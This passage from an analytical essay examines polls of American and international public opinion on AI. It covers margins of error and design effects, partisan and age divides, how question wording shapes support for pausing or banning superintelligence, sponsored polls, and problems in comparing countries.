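Readers can at least compare the direction of different pollsters' trends. Most show a growing share of people expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs. That share rose from 73% to 79% in Gallup's surveys between 2025 and 2026, and from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's between April 2025 and March 2026. The exception is YouGov's opt-in poll for the Economist, which found 63% in February 2026, not significantly different from September 2025.

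Annenberg repeated some of its questions in June and July, mostly with the same people. Its topline report shows opposition to local data centres rising from 49% to 61% in four months. The increase is 11.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 16.6) across the full samples and 12.5 points (9.0 to 16.1) among the 1,241 people who took part both times. The second interval is narrower because comparing the same people removes chance differences between the two samples. Views of AI's overall impact and of regulation did not change significantly.

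### What a margin of error of 2.9 points means

AP-NORC states a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points for its September poll. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin for a result near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*) = 0.98 / √*n*

With 2,140 people this gives 0.98 / 46.3 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points. The stated margin is larger because pollsters weight their samples. If young men rarely answer, each one who does counts for several people, and the result depends more on those few men.

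Suppose a pollster interviews 100 people and gives 50 of them a weight of 1 and the other 50 a weight of 3. The usual approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, here 200² / 500 = 80. The 100 interviews therefore provide about as much information as an unweighted sample of 80.

AP-NORC's effective sample can be worked out backwards from its margin:

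*n* = (0.98 / 0.029)² ≈ 1,140

The 2,140 interviews therefore give about the same precision as 1,140 from a simple random sample. The ratio between the two numbers, about 1.9, is called the design effect. AP-NORC (2026) confirms in the method statement for a January poll that the poll's margins include this effect. Some pollsters leave it out, which makes their polls look more precise than they are.

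The loss matters most for subgroups. AP-NORC (2026) reports margins of error by party for an April poll of 2,596 adults. The overall margin was 2.6 points, but it was 4.3 for Republicans, 3.8 for Democrats and 6.0 for everyone else. If the September sample had the same mix of parties, its smaller size would raise the party margins to about 4.7, 4.2 and 6.6.

A difference between two groups is less certain than either group's own figure. The margins combine as

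√(4.7² + 4.2²) ≈ 6.3

Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too fast (76% to 54%), a gap that is very hard to explain by chance. A five-point gap would have been within the margin of error for the difference between the parties, although a reader who applied the headline margin of 2.9 points might have thought it reliable.

The margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled. It does not account for a badly worded question, or for the possibility that people who refuse surveys feel differently about AI. AP-NORC's January poll had a response rate of 7.1%, counting refusals to join the panel.

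### Party

Until recently the parties hardly differed. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. A year later the figures were 49% and 56%, so the gap opened because Democrats became more concerned.

The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. In an Economist/YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. That gap is five points, compared with 22 in AP-NORC's September poll. Between the two polls, the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown and President Trump opposed one, which may have pushed some Republicans towards his position. Differences between the pollsters could also explain much of the change, and only repeating the same question would settle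 the matter.

In Annenberg's summer poll, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Yet Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. People can want regulation without trusting the current administration to carry it out. AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

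Annenberg calls AI regulation relatively unpolarised, based on a question about whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight.

Figures for independents need particular care. Annenberg's press release says that 72% of independents wanted more regulation in the spring, but its topline report on the same survey gives 61%. The topline counts people who stated no party with the independents, which probably explains the difference. That group had only 162 members, so its margin of error is about ten points.

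### Age and AI use

Young adults have turned against AI fastest. Gallup found that 47% of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 27% in 2024. In a June survey that Pew Research Center reported in August, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first time a majority of that age group had been. The share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, according to Pew's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (2026).

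In YouGov's late May poll, by contrast, 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older people. AP-NORC found more worry about speed among people under 30 than among those over 60. The polls use different age bands. YouGov's respondents are also volunteers, so random samples like AP-NORC's deserve more trust on young adults.

Views on competition with China also vary by age. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 56% of people aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 26% of those under 30. Among Republicans the figure was 54%, and among Democrats 34%. Language about a race is therefore likely to appeal to an older and more Republican audience.

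Frequent AI users are more positive about AI, though not in every respect. Annenberg's summer survey compared people who had not used AI in the past month with those who had used it many times or almost every day.

| Expect AI to have a negative effect on | Non-users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 31% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 57% |
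| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% |

Heavy use of AI may make people more optimistic about it, or optimists may use it more. People who are more familiar with AI are not less worried about jobs or privacy. Age does not explain the overall pattern, because young people are more negative about AI even though more of them use it. In the same survey, 15% of adults under 30 had not used it in the past month, compared with 34% of those 65 and over.

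Trends among users and non-users are harder to interpret because people change groups. The share of Annenberg's non-users with a negative view rose from 46% to 54% between winter and summer, while the public as a whole did not become more negative. But the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month also grew, from 16% to 21%, and some of the new non-users may have been disappointed users who already had a low opinion of AI. Over a longer period, non-use has fallen. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) put the share who never use AI for personal activities at 51% in April 2025 and 38% that November.

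In Quinnipiac's March poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very concerned about it (50%) than those who said they knew hardly anything (31%).

### Ranking the worries

The six areas in Annenberg's summer survey can be ranked fairly because the same people answered the same question about each. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years was 69% for privacy, 61% for children's safety online, 58% for jobs, 51% for the accuracy of online news, 48% for the environment and 40% for education. The figures for children's safety and jobs are too close to rank with confidence. In the winter survey, medical research was the only area with a clearly positive outlook, with 57% expecting a positive effect.

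Annenberg did not ask about loss of control or extinction. Results for those worries exist, but they come from other questions:

| Worry | What people were answering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Effect of AI on employment (Annenberg) | 58% negative |
| Misinformation | Effect on the accuracy of online news (Annenberg) | 51% negative |
| Data centres | New ones in their area (Annenberg) | 61% opposed |
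| Loss of control | Importance of keeping AI under human control (AP-NORC) | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Extinction | Concern that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac) | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Sorting this table by percentage would put loss of control first and jobs fourth, but that order would result from differences between the questions. It is easier to call a goal important than to predict a bad outcome. When AP-NORC asked about workers and human control in the same way, the percentages were about equal.

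Concern about data centres also has little to do with the fate of humanity. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of those who opposed a data centre in their community cited electricity costs, 64% cited water use and 41% cited noise.

The 73% figure for concern about extinction is the one most likely to be misused. Quinnipiac's question included both "could" and "potentially", and people can be somewhat concerned about something very unlikely, such as a house fire. Asking about probability gives a much lower number. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

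Some people may also have been expressing a general dislike of AI. When Quinnipiac asked in March how concerned people were about AI, without mentioning survival, 38% were very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned. In September, the figures for concern about human survival were 38% and 35%. The polls were six months apart, so the similarity is weak evidence, but one would expect it if many respondents hardly distinguished between the two questions.

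Quinnipiac's September poll also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) or autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). This result weakens the case for citing the 73% as public fear of machines that escape control.

### Do people call AI a test or a mirror unprompted?

For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the consultancy Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 adults answer questions aloud between 23 March and 3 April, then transcribed and sorted the recordings. Spoken answers can show which metaphors people would use themselves, which a multiple-choice poll cannot. The first question was "Broadly speaking, can you say how you feel about artificial intelligence?"

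The largest group, 33%, were "concerned but mixed". Their most common worries were a lack of regulation, lost jobs, and misinformation and deepfakes. A few people remarked that even AI's builders did not seem to be in control of it. Slingshot reports no theme of humanity facing a test of its maturity or of AI reflecting human values.

This is modest evidence that the two frames are rare in ordinary speech. A theme has to be fairly common before an analyst gives it a category. If 2% of respondents, about 22 people, had called AI a mirror, the firm could have filed their answers under another category.

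Only the opening question tests what people say unprompted, because later ones gave respondents a lot of material, including Elon Musk's statement that AI is an "existential risk for human civilization". The question about war first described Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. One man replied that "OpenAI are traitors to humanity and Anthropic should get a medal". His answer fails the first question on the checklist for the test frame because he was judging the character of two companies.

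Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah quoted in the Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, came closer to the test frame. She could not see why competition with China should stop Americans from being "more human about it and more humane about it". Her remark was about how a people ought to behave, which is the part of the test frame that plain risk warnings lack. But she was talking only about one country and did not suggest that its survival depended on how it behaved. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the film *Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control AI. His main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

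## Judging polls on slowing or stopping superintelligence

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an American research group that favours regulation. The poll asked about two similar policies. 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they "can demonstrate they can control them". But given a choice between mandatory safety standards and a ban on any AI more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe, only 21% chose the ban. A campaigner could therefore cite the poll as proof that Americans want to halt superintelligence, and an AI company could cite it as proof that they don't.

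### The main polls side by side

The institute's best-known result comes from a survey of 1,118 voters that YouGov ran for it in September 2023. PC Gamer reported the result in *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. Two years later, the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which works to steer technology away from large-scale risks. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents the findings, and the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises them.

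Several pollsters asked about the subject in September 2026. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, polled people on a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that Bryson Gillette had polled voters again. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll came from organisations that don't campaign on AI.

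| Poll | Sample | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | 1,118 voters | Whether regulation should aim to "actively prevent AI superintelligence" | Agree 63%, disagree 16%, don't know 21% |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How developers should proceed with "superhuman AI" | Never build it 30%, only once safe and controllable 34%, ambiguous 16%, normal business or faster 16% |
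| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or "regulatory guardrails" | Ban 21%, guardrails 66%, not sure 13% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Whether they support a temporary pause on advanced AI plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | Support 68%, oppose 25% |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Americans | Views on AI development | Slow it, but not stop it |
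| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Which of four options for AI companies comes closest to their view | Stop "until their safety can be evaluated" 30%, slow down 47% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | Oppose 58% |

Only one figure in the table, the Future of Life Institute's 30%, measures how many people would never allow superintelligence, whatever the evidence on safety. The larger figures come from questions that attached a condition, combined two policies or did not specify how long a ban would last.

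Reporters often blur these differences. PC Gamer described the 2023 question as being about both "delaying" superintelligence and preventing it from "ever being achieved". Someone who wants ten more years of safety research would support a delay but not a permanent ban. The article also called the jury "definitely unanimous", although 37% of respondents did not agree.

Data for Progress asked voters about a bill that combines two policies. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Voters who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both, so the 68% measures support for the package. Support for either policy alone could be higher or lower.

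### What else people could choose

Poll results seem to depend more on the alternative offered than on anything else. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between three pairs of options. They preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban by 66% to 21%. The poll described the ban in nearly the same way both times, yet support for it was 42 points lower when the alternative was mandatory standards.

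The best way to measure such an effect would be a split-ballot test, in which a pollster gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen parts of a sample. The institute used split samples for some topics, but apparently not for this one. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which prints the questions, lists a separate sample size for questions that only some people answered, but lists none for the three pairs. If everyone answered all three, at least 42% of the sample preferred the ban to no regulation and then did not choose it over standards. Their first answers may have influenced their later ones, but hardly enough to explain a change that large.

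The institute concludes that support for the ban is mostly "a refusal of the unregulated alternative". That is a fair reading, although the poll made the standards sound attractive by describing guardrails that would stop AI from helping to create bioweapons "and from evading human control". Anyone who believed that had little reason to want a ban. If nobody yet knows how to build such a guardrail for superintelligence, a law that really required one would also stop companies from building superintelligence, and many of the 66% may not have realised this.

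A pause would also raise the question of whether to work with other countries, and here too answers seem to depend on the alternative offered. In the institute's poll, 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed it. In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a voter file, whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. They split 51% to 49%. Republicans in the institute's poll favoured shared standards by 49% to 33%, while six in ten Republicans in the Fox poll preferred to act alone. The comparison is only suggestive, because the samples differed and the Fox poll left almost nobody undecided.

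### "Until proven safe" and "never"

The Future of Life Institute's headline figure of 64% combines the 30% who would never allow superhuman AI with the 34% who would allow it once it is safe and controllable. Someone in the second group might be content to see it built in five years. The institute also reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" until developers prove advanced AI safe. That result comes from a separate question and matches the headline figure by coincidence, so the two are easy to confuse.

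Quinnipiac's 30% does not confirm the Future of Life Institute's 30% for "never". The match is another coincidence, because Quinnipiac counted people who want companies to stop temporarily, until someone can evaluate the safety of their systems. That condition is fairly easy to meet, since a government could test a system in months, whereas proving that a superintelligence is safe might take decades.

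Quinnipiac found less than half as much support for a conditional halt as the Future of Life Institute did. One likely reason is that Quinnipiac's respondents could choose a slowdown instead, while Bryson Gillette asked people to rate each approach separately, so they could support both a pause and several other policies. The polls were a year apart and described the technology differently, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the answer options.

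### Definitions, cures and China

The 2025 survey shows how much a definition can matter. The same people answered questions about "expert-level AI", which matches skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best humans at virtually all tasks. These are close to AGI and superintelligence. For expert-level AI, 17% said that nobody should ever develop it and 40% said it should be developed only once it is safe. For superhuman AI, 30% and 34% gave those answers. Describing a more powerful AI raised support for a permanent ban by 13 points, but raised the combined share of the two cautious answers by only seven.

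The descriptions also contained claims that might sway respondents. The second one said that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take "months or even weeks". It also said that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

Respondents also rated lists of benefits and risks. Curing diseases was the most persuasive benefit of expert-level AI, with 83% calling it a good reason to develop the technology. For superhuman AI, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it, and 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to. If the questionnaire followed the order of the published report, people rated these benefits and risks before they said whether developers should go ahead, and most still wanted conditions. The survey had no comparison group that read nothing about benefits, so it cannot show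 whether reading about cures made people more permissive.

Mentioning China does not seem to remove the majority for caution. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covers an Axios Harris poll whose question did not mention China. The split was almost the same, with 77% preferring to get AI right slowly and 23% preferring to move fast. But the first question was about national policy and the second about businesses, and that difference could hide an effect of naming China. An experiment to test for this effect would need to vary only the mention of China.

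Poll results can be even harder to interpret when both options mention rivals. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to AI over a race to build the most powerful systems. According to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*, the careful approach meant keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter worried about China could choose it without wanting American companies to fall behind.

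A voter could want "careful" AI development without wanting it to be slow, for example by expecting companies to test carefully but quickly. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), an advocacy group's list of polls, gives the Fox result under the heading "80% of Voters Say Go Slow on AI Development", and Fox's own headline was similar.

### Agreeing, and not knowing

Some people, especially those with no settled opinion, tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. The AI Policy Institute's three highest figures for controlling AI, between 82% and 86%, all came from agree-or-disagree questions. One combined the claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI with the claim that Congress should ensure that the risk "is addressed", so a voter who wanted oversight but doubted the risk could not answer accurately.

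The Future of Life Institute's survey shows signs of the same tendency. Among people who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development. "Heavily regulated development" was that group's most popular approach, so at least 52% supported it too, and some people must have supported both. Among respondents who knew least about what AI can do, 39% supported unrestricted development, even though the group's two favourite approaches were heavy regulation and an immediate pause. Agreeing with everything is a simpler explanation than subtle views about different kinds of AI, though some of these people may have had such views.

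Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, could inflate support for racing ahead as well as for a ban. A pollster could measure it by asking half the sample whether they agree that companies *should not* build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it, and the other half whether they agree that companies *should be free to* do so. If 82% agreed with the first statement and 30% with the second, at least 12% of the sample would probably agree with whichever statement they were shown.

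Leaving out "don't know" can change a headline without changing anyone's mind. In the 2023 poll, 63% agreed with preventing superintelligence and 21% didn't know. Among people who gave an opinion, the share in favour was

63 / (63 + 16) ≈ 80%

That matches Fox's eight in ten, though the Fox poll asked only about care. The reverse calculation can be done for the Axios Harris poll, whose two published answers add up to 100% and so leave out undecided people. If 21% had said "don't know", and each side had lost the same proportion of its supporters, the result would have been about 61% to 18% instead of 77% to 23%.

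### How firm are these opinions?

Support for banning advanced AI fell 42 points when a new alternative appeared, which suggests that many people have no fixed view on it. Support for banning local data centres fell 19 points, less than half as much. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between banning them and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with guardrails, 38% did. People can picture a data centre near their home and may have heard neighbours argue about it, but few have had to decide what they think about limits on AI more powerful than today's.

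Polls can also test how firm support is by including counterarguments. The institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the printed wording does not support this. In the pairing that produced 78% support for standards, neither option mentions a drawback of standards, such as cost or slower innovation. Support for oversight was usually lower in the questions that did quote critics. It was 65% for a formal safety review and 59% for government testing focused on national security. These questions asked about different policies, so the lower figures cannot be attributed entirely to the counterarguments.

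The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University of Maryland, told respondents that some experts fear highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable, and that others disagree, before asking what the government should do. Answers given after such a briefing are a better guide than unbriefed answers to what people would think after a public debate, but a worse guide to what people think now, since most voters have had no briefing.

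The Future of Life Institute suggests that informed people are more cautious about superhuman AI. Its evidence is that 72% of people who scored high on AI knowledge would never allow it or would wait until it is safe, compared with 49% of those who scored low. But the score counted people as correct if they said that AI can already deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down. People who believe those things have a reason to be cautious, so the score partly measures worry about AI. A test of, say, how companies train models would be fairer.

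People are also still getting used to AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Opinions based on such recent experience may change again.

### Do sponsored polls manufacture concern?

Sponsors decide what to ask and how to phrase it. In September 2025, a poll published by the campaign group Demand Progress asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance" to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. Respondents who had never thought of AI blackmail learned about it from the question. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

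The published majorities also tend to support the publisher's own position. The AI Policy Institute argues for standards instead of a ban, and found that voters preferred standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. The Future of Life Institute wants advanced AI held back until it is safe, and found 64% support for a pause. AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network as saying that voters were sending a clear message and "that's why we need AI legislation now". This pattern doesn't require dishonesty, because if most people have no firm view on the details, a group can find a majority for each of several different policies and publicise the one it prefers.

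There are also some reasons to doubt the sampling. Bryson Gillette says it selected all respondents at random and reached them by text message and through an online panel. A random sample from a volunteer panel still includes only volunteers. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels and defends them with a 2023 test in which YouGov repeated some of its questions and got similar answers. But YouGov's panel is also opt-in and the wording was identical, so the test could not reveal a bias shared by opt-in panels or caused by the wording.

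But independent polls also find public unease about AI, so sponsors didn't invent it. In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% were more excited. Pew's survey that month found 52% and 9%. Concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about three to one in the advocacy group's poll and by almost six to one in Pew's, partly because Pew offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer. Quinnipiac found that 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. AP-NORC, which also used a random sample, found that 64% think AI is developing too fast, as reported by Labow.

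The two June polls differ on how concerned young people are. The AI Policy Institute found that only 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited, compared with 55% of adults under 30 in Pew's survey. Pew's random sample is more trustworthy for young adults, so in this case the sponsored poll probably understated their concern.

Polls with no obvious campaign behind them also differ on how many people think AI is moving too fast. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people through web panels in March and found that 57% thought so, with 15% not sure. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% for an Economist/YouGov poll in May. People can think AI is moving too fast and still hope it succeeds. In the Blue Rose survey, optimists about AI's future outnumbered pessimists by 44% to 41%.

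Independent polls therefore support the claim that most Americans are uneasy about AI and would like it to develop more slowly, but they do not show majority support for stopping it. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and Quinnipiac found that fewer than a third supported even a temporary stop.

### Salience and the midterms

Voters can favour a ban on superintelligence and still choose a candidate because of the price of food. To measure salience, a poll has to ask people to name the country's most important problems, or to rank AI against issues such as health care and immigration. The table includes neither kind of question. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can make that prediction about an issue that will never affect their own vote.

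Four days before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Mousicos suggested that fear of AI could influence who controlled Congress. Her main evidence was that 58% of voters opposed building superintelligence and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control of it. Neither figure shows that anyone would change their vote. Voters would also find it hard to act on this fear by switching parties, because few Americans think either party has an advantage on AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

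Candidates seemed to think voters cared more about data centres than about superintelligence. According to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), most Democrats asked about Sanders's proposed pause on data centres in late 2025 rejected it. By August 2026, candidates across the political spectrum were calling for state-level pauses. But likely Democratic presidential candidates avoided taking a position on Sanders's plan to pause AI itself.

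In Michigan's 7th congressional district, William Lawrence won the Democratic nomination in August partly by appealing to fears about data centres, according to Common Dreams. He also wanted to pause the development of AI models, so his nomination cannot show which message helped him, or whether voters preferred him for other reasons. A general election result is even harder to interpret, because party loyalty and the president's popularity also affect it. Better evidence would come from a survey that asked people before the election which issue mattered most to them and afterwards how they had voted, or from comparing similar districts with and without a proposed data centre.

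The Schneier on Security essay *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*, written before the elections, describes opposition to data centres as politically diverse but still local.

The importance voters give to AI could change quickly. In a discussion published by The Argument, Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the dangers of AI remain theoretical to voters until they feel its effects in their own lives. They pointed out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Yank-Jacobs worried that it might take a crisis for voters to care about the issue.

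### Checking a headline

These questions help to judge a headline such as "Most Americans want superintelligence banned":

1. Did the pollster ask about a ban? People who oppose building superintelligence, or want it delayed, may not want a law against it.
2. Would the ban be permanent? If the figure includes people who chose "until proven safe", look for the share who said "never".
3. What else could people choose? A ban looks much more popular when the only alternative is no regulation.
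4. What did respondents read first? Look for the definition of superintelligence and for any list of risks or benefits.
5. Did people have to agree or disagree with a statement? If so, look for a poll that offered a choice between policies.
6. Does the percentage include people who didn't know?
7. Who answered? A sample of likely voters leaves out many adults, and an opt-in panel may misjudge the young.
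8. Who paid for the poll, and has an independent pollster asked a similar question?
9. Is there any evidence that people would vote on the issue?

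## Comparing countries, and experts with the public

Americans worry about AI more than people in most other countries do. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), half of adults in the United States and in Italy were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The median across 25 countries was 34%, and South Korea had the lowest figure, at 16%. Within the United States, AI experts are far more hopeful than the public. Both gaps are probably real, but differences in sampling, question wording and how people tend to answer surveys can exaggerate them, and few of the questions used to measure them are about AGI.

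### What the international surveys asked

The polling company Ipsos runs a yearly survey called the AI Monitor. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reprints many of the 2025 results, and the previous edition reprints many from 2024. Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the accountancy firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025).

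| Survey | What people were asked | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | Whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | More concerned: United States 50%, Italy 50%, South Korea 16% |
| Pew, 2025 | Whether they trust their own country to regulate AI effectively | India 89%, United States 44% |
| Ipsos, 2024 | Whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | China 83%, United States 39% |
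| Ipsos, 2025 | Whether they trust their government to regulate AI responsibly | Singapore 81%, Indonesia 76%, average 54%, United States 31% |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2024–25 | Whether they trust AI systems | Emerging economies 57%, advanced economies 39% |

These questions measure different things. Someone can think AI products are useful and still distrust the government that regulates them. Even similar questions give different results. In Pew's survey, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 31% in Ipsos's.

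The 2026 AI Monitor covered 32 countries. According to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. Like Americans, people in Canada, Australia and Great Britain are more nervous and less excited about AI than people in other countries.

None of the questions in the table mentions AGI, extinction or loss of control, which is typical of the field. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found AGI almost absent from the empirical work. About 28% of the studies covered the United States and 8% covered China. Pew did not survey China, but it asked people elsewhere whether they trusted China to regulate AI. A median of 27% did, compared with 37% for the United States and 53% for the European Union. The finding that 83% of Chinese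 respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products therefore does not show whether they fear superintelligence.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Pollsters recruit people differently in different countries. For a poll commissioned by Google in autumn 2025, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries. The Americans came from KnowledgePanel, which recruits its members at random. Everyone else came from volunteer panels and "river sampling", which recruits people as they browse the web. Any gap between the United States and India in that poll therefore reflects the sampling methods as well as the countries.

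Online samples are a particular problem in poorer countries, where they leave out people without internet access and overrepresent urban, educated and well-off people, who are more likely to use AI and may expect to profit from it. Pew avoided this problem by interviewing people face to face in countries such as India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Only 14% of its Indian respondents had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half in the United States and Japan. A sample of Indian internet users would presumably have heard much more.

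Pew's results are also harder to compare across countries because it surveyed people by telephone in Britain, Germany and Japan, and through an online panel in the United States. In India, politeness towards a visiting interviewer may account for part of the 89% trust in the country's own regulation.

*What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews that Anthropic's AI interviewer held with users of the company's chatbot, Claude, in 159 countries. The interviews are a rich source of opinions in people's own words. One South Korean software engineer said that "humanity has never dealt with something smarter than itself", which is close to the test frame, though it makes no judgement about character. But people who dislike AI enough to avoid it could not take part, so despite the large sample, the interviews cannot show what share of South Koreans think this way.

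Habits of answering also differ between countries. Suppose that in two countries 40% of people are excited about AI and 50% are nervous about it. In the second country, however, three in ten respondents agree with every statement a pollster reads out, while the other seven answer sincerely. A survey there will find

Excited: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%

Nervous: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%

A newspaper could then run a headline saying that the second country is much more excited about AI, by 58% to 40%, although sincere opinions in the two countries are identical. Subtracting the percentage who are nervous from the percentage who are excited removes most of the distortion, giving −10 points in the first country and −7 in the second.

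Real surveys show signs of such habits. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) charts agreement with eight statements from the 2025 AI Monitor, some expressing hope about AI and others nervousness. Japan has some of the lowest agreement throughout, while agreement is very high in China and Indonesia. A country that agrees with neither kind of statement may be uninterested in AI or reluctant to agree with anything, so it would be wrong to call it pessimistic. Middle answers are also hard to interpret. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) found that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint of rating scales more often than students in the United States and Canada. In South Korea, the largest group chose the middle answer to Pew's question about concern and excitement.

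Translation also makes countries harder to compare. The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which sounds more like a versatile product than a rival to human intelligence. A pollster comparing fear of AGI in China and Britain would do better to describe what the system can do than to use the term.

In China, people may also hesitate to criticise something the government promotes. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) measured this reluctance in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* using list experiments, in which half the sample sees a list of harmless statements and the other half sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with it. Support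 for the Communist Party was about 90% when the researchers asked directly, but between 50% and 70% in the list experiments.

AI is a much safer subject than the party, so the effect on AI polls is probably smaller. A list experiment could measure it, with a statement such as "I worry that the government is developing AI too fast".

### Why parts of Asia seem more optimistic

South Korea offers the best evidence that some of the difference is real. Pew surveyed people there by telephone, so the result doesn't come from an online panel of enthusiasts, and South Koreans can criticise their government freely. The share who were mainly concerned was 34 points lower than in the United States. A preference for middle answers could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

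A common economic explanation is that people whose lives improved quickly as their countries adopted new technology may expect AI to continue the improvement, whereas people in rich countries have more to lose. Gillespie and colleagues found higher trust in emerging economies, which fits this explanation. Singapore and South Korea fit it less well because both are already rich, although they became rich within living memory.

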